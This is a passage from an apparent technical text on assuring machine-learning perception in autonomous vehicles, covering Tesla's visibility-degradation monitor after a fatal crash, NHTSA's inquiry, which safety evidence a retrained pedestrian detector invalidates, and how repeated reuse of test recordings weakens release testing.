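Tesla changed the degradation detection system after the fatal crash. According to Jalopnik, the new version would have affected three of the nine crashes, which shows that correcting a monitor after one accident may leave most of the known failures in place. This figure doesn't measure how often the monitor works in general, because crashes it prevented never appear in crash reports. NHTSA also believes that limits in Tesla's data and labelling may have led to under-reporting. A developer who can't identify which crashes happened with the system engaged can't calculate a reliable indicator from them.

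NHTSA has not ruled that the software is defective. Its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, still refers to a "potential failure" to detect the conditions and alert the driver in time, and asks for more information. The reported findings are already enough reason for an assessor to reject any claim that a camera-based monitor will detect poor visibility, unless tests in natural glare, fog and dust support it.

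### What a retrained detector invalidates

Developers will respond to such findings by changing the monitor or retraining the detector. Paterson and colleagues repeat the assurance of deployment for every update of the component. Changes other than retraining also matter. In their stop-sign example, the vehicle's computer needs a compact version of the network that stores its weights with less precision. This can reduce performance, so they repeat the verification on the vehicle's hardware. The lower precision can also shift the scores, so a threshold selected on the development computer may reject different detections on the vehicle.

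| Part of the shuttle's safety case | After retraining the detector |
|---|---|
| Hazard analysis, accepted risk and the two limits | Still valid if the ODD and the rest of the vehicle are unchanged |
| Threshold, calibration, AUROC, error among accepted detections and retention | Invalid, because the scores have changed |
| Counts of missed pedestrians and the reasons for them | Invalid, because the new version misses different people |
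| Monitors that read the detector's internal activations | Invalid until the developers refit and retest them |
| Staged tests of the laser scanner | Still valid if the scanner's software is unchanged |
| Recorded sequences and their labels | Reusable as test data only if nobody used them for retraining |
| Reference values for the indicators | Invalid, because the normal alarm rate may be different |
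| Error rates from months of driving with the old version | Evidence about the old version only |

Evidence about an old detector does not carry over to a new one just because the new one finds more pedestrians overall. Suppose the old detector found 950 of 1,000 pedestrians and the new one finds 960, but misses 15 that the old one found. If those 15 are all wheelchair users, the update has increased the risk to wheelchair users, and the developers will see this only if they compare the two versions person by person.

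The developers can run the new detector on their stored recordings instead of driving every route again. But reusing the same test for each version weakens it. If ten versions all just exceed the 1% limit, and each has a 2.5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 25%. The developers can plan for this by dividing the 2.5% among the ten releases. Each test then needs at least 597 sequences without an error instead of 368, but this still takes much less recording than 368 new sequences for every release. The calculation holds only if the results of one test do not influence the next version. In practice, engineers want to look at the failures and add similar recordings to the training data, and once they do, they need new test sequences.
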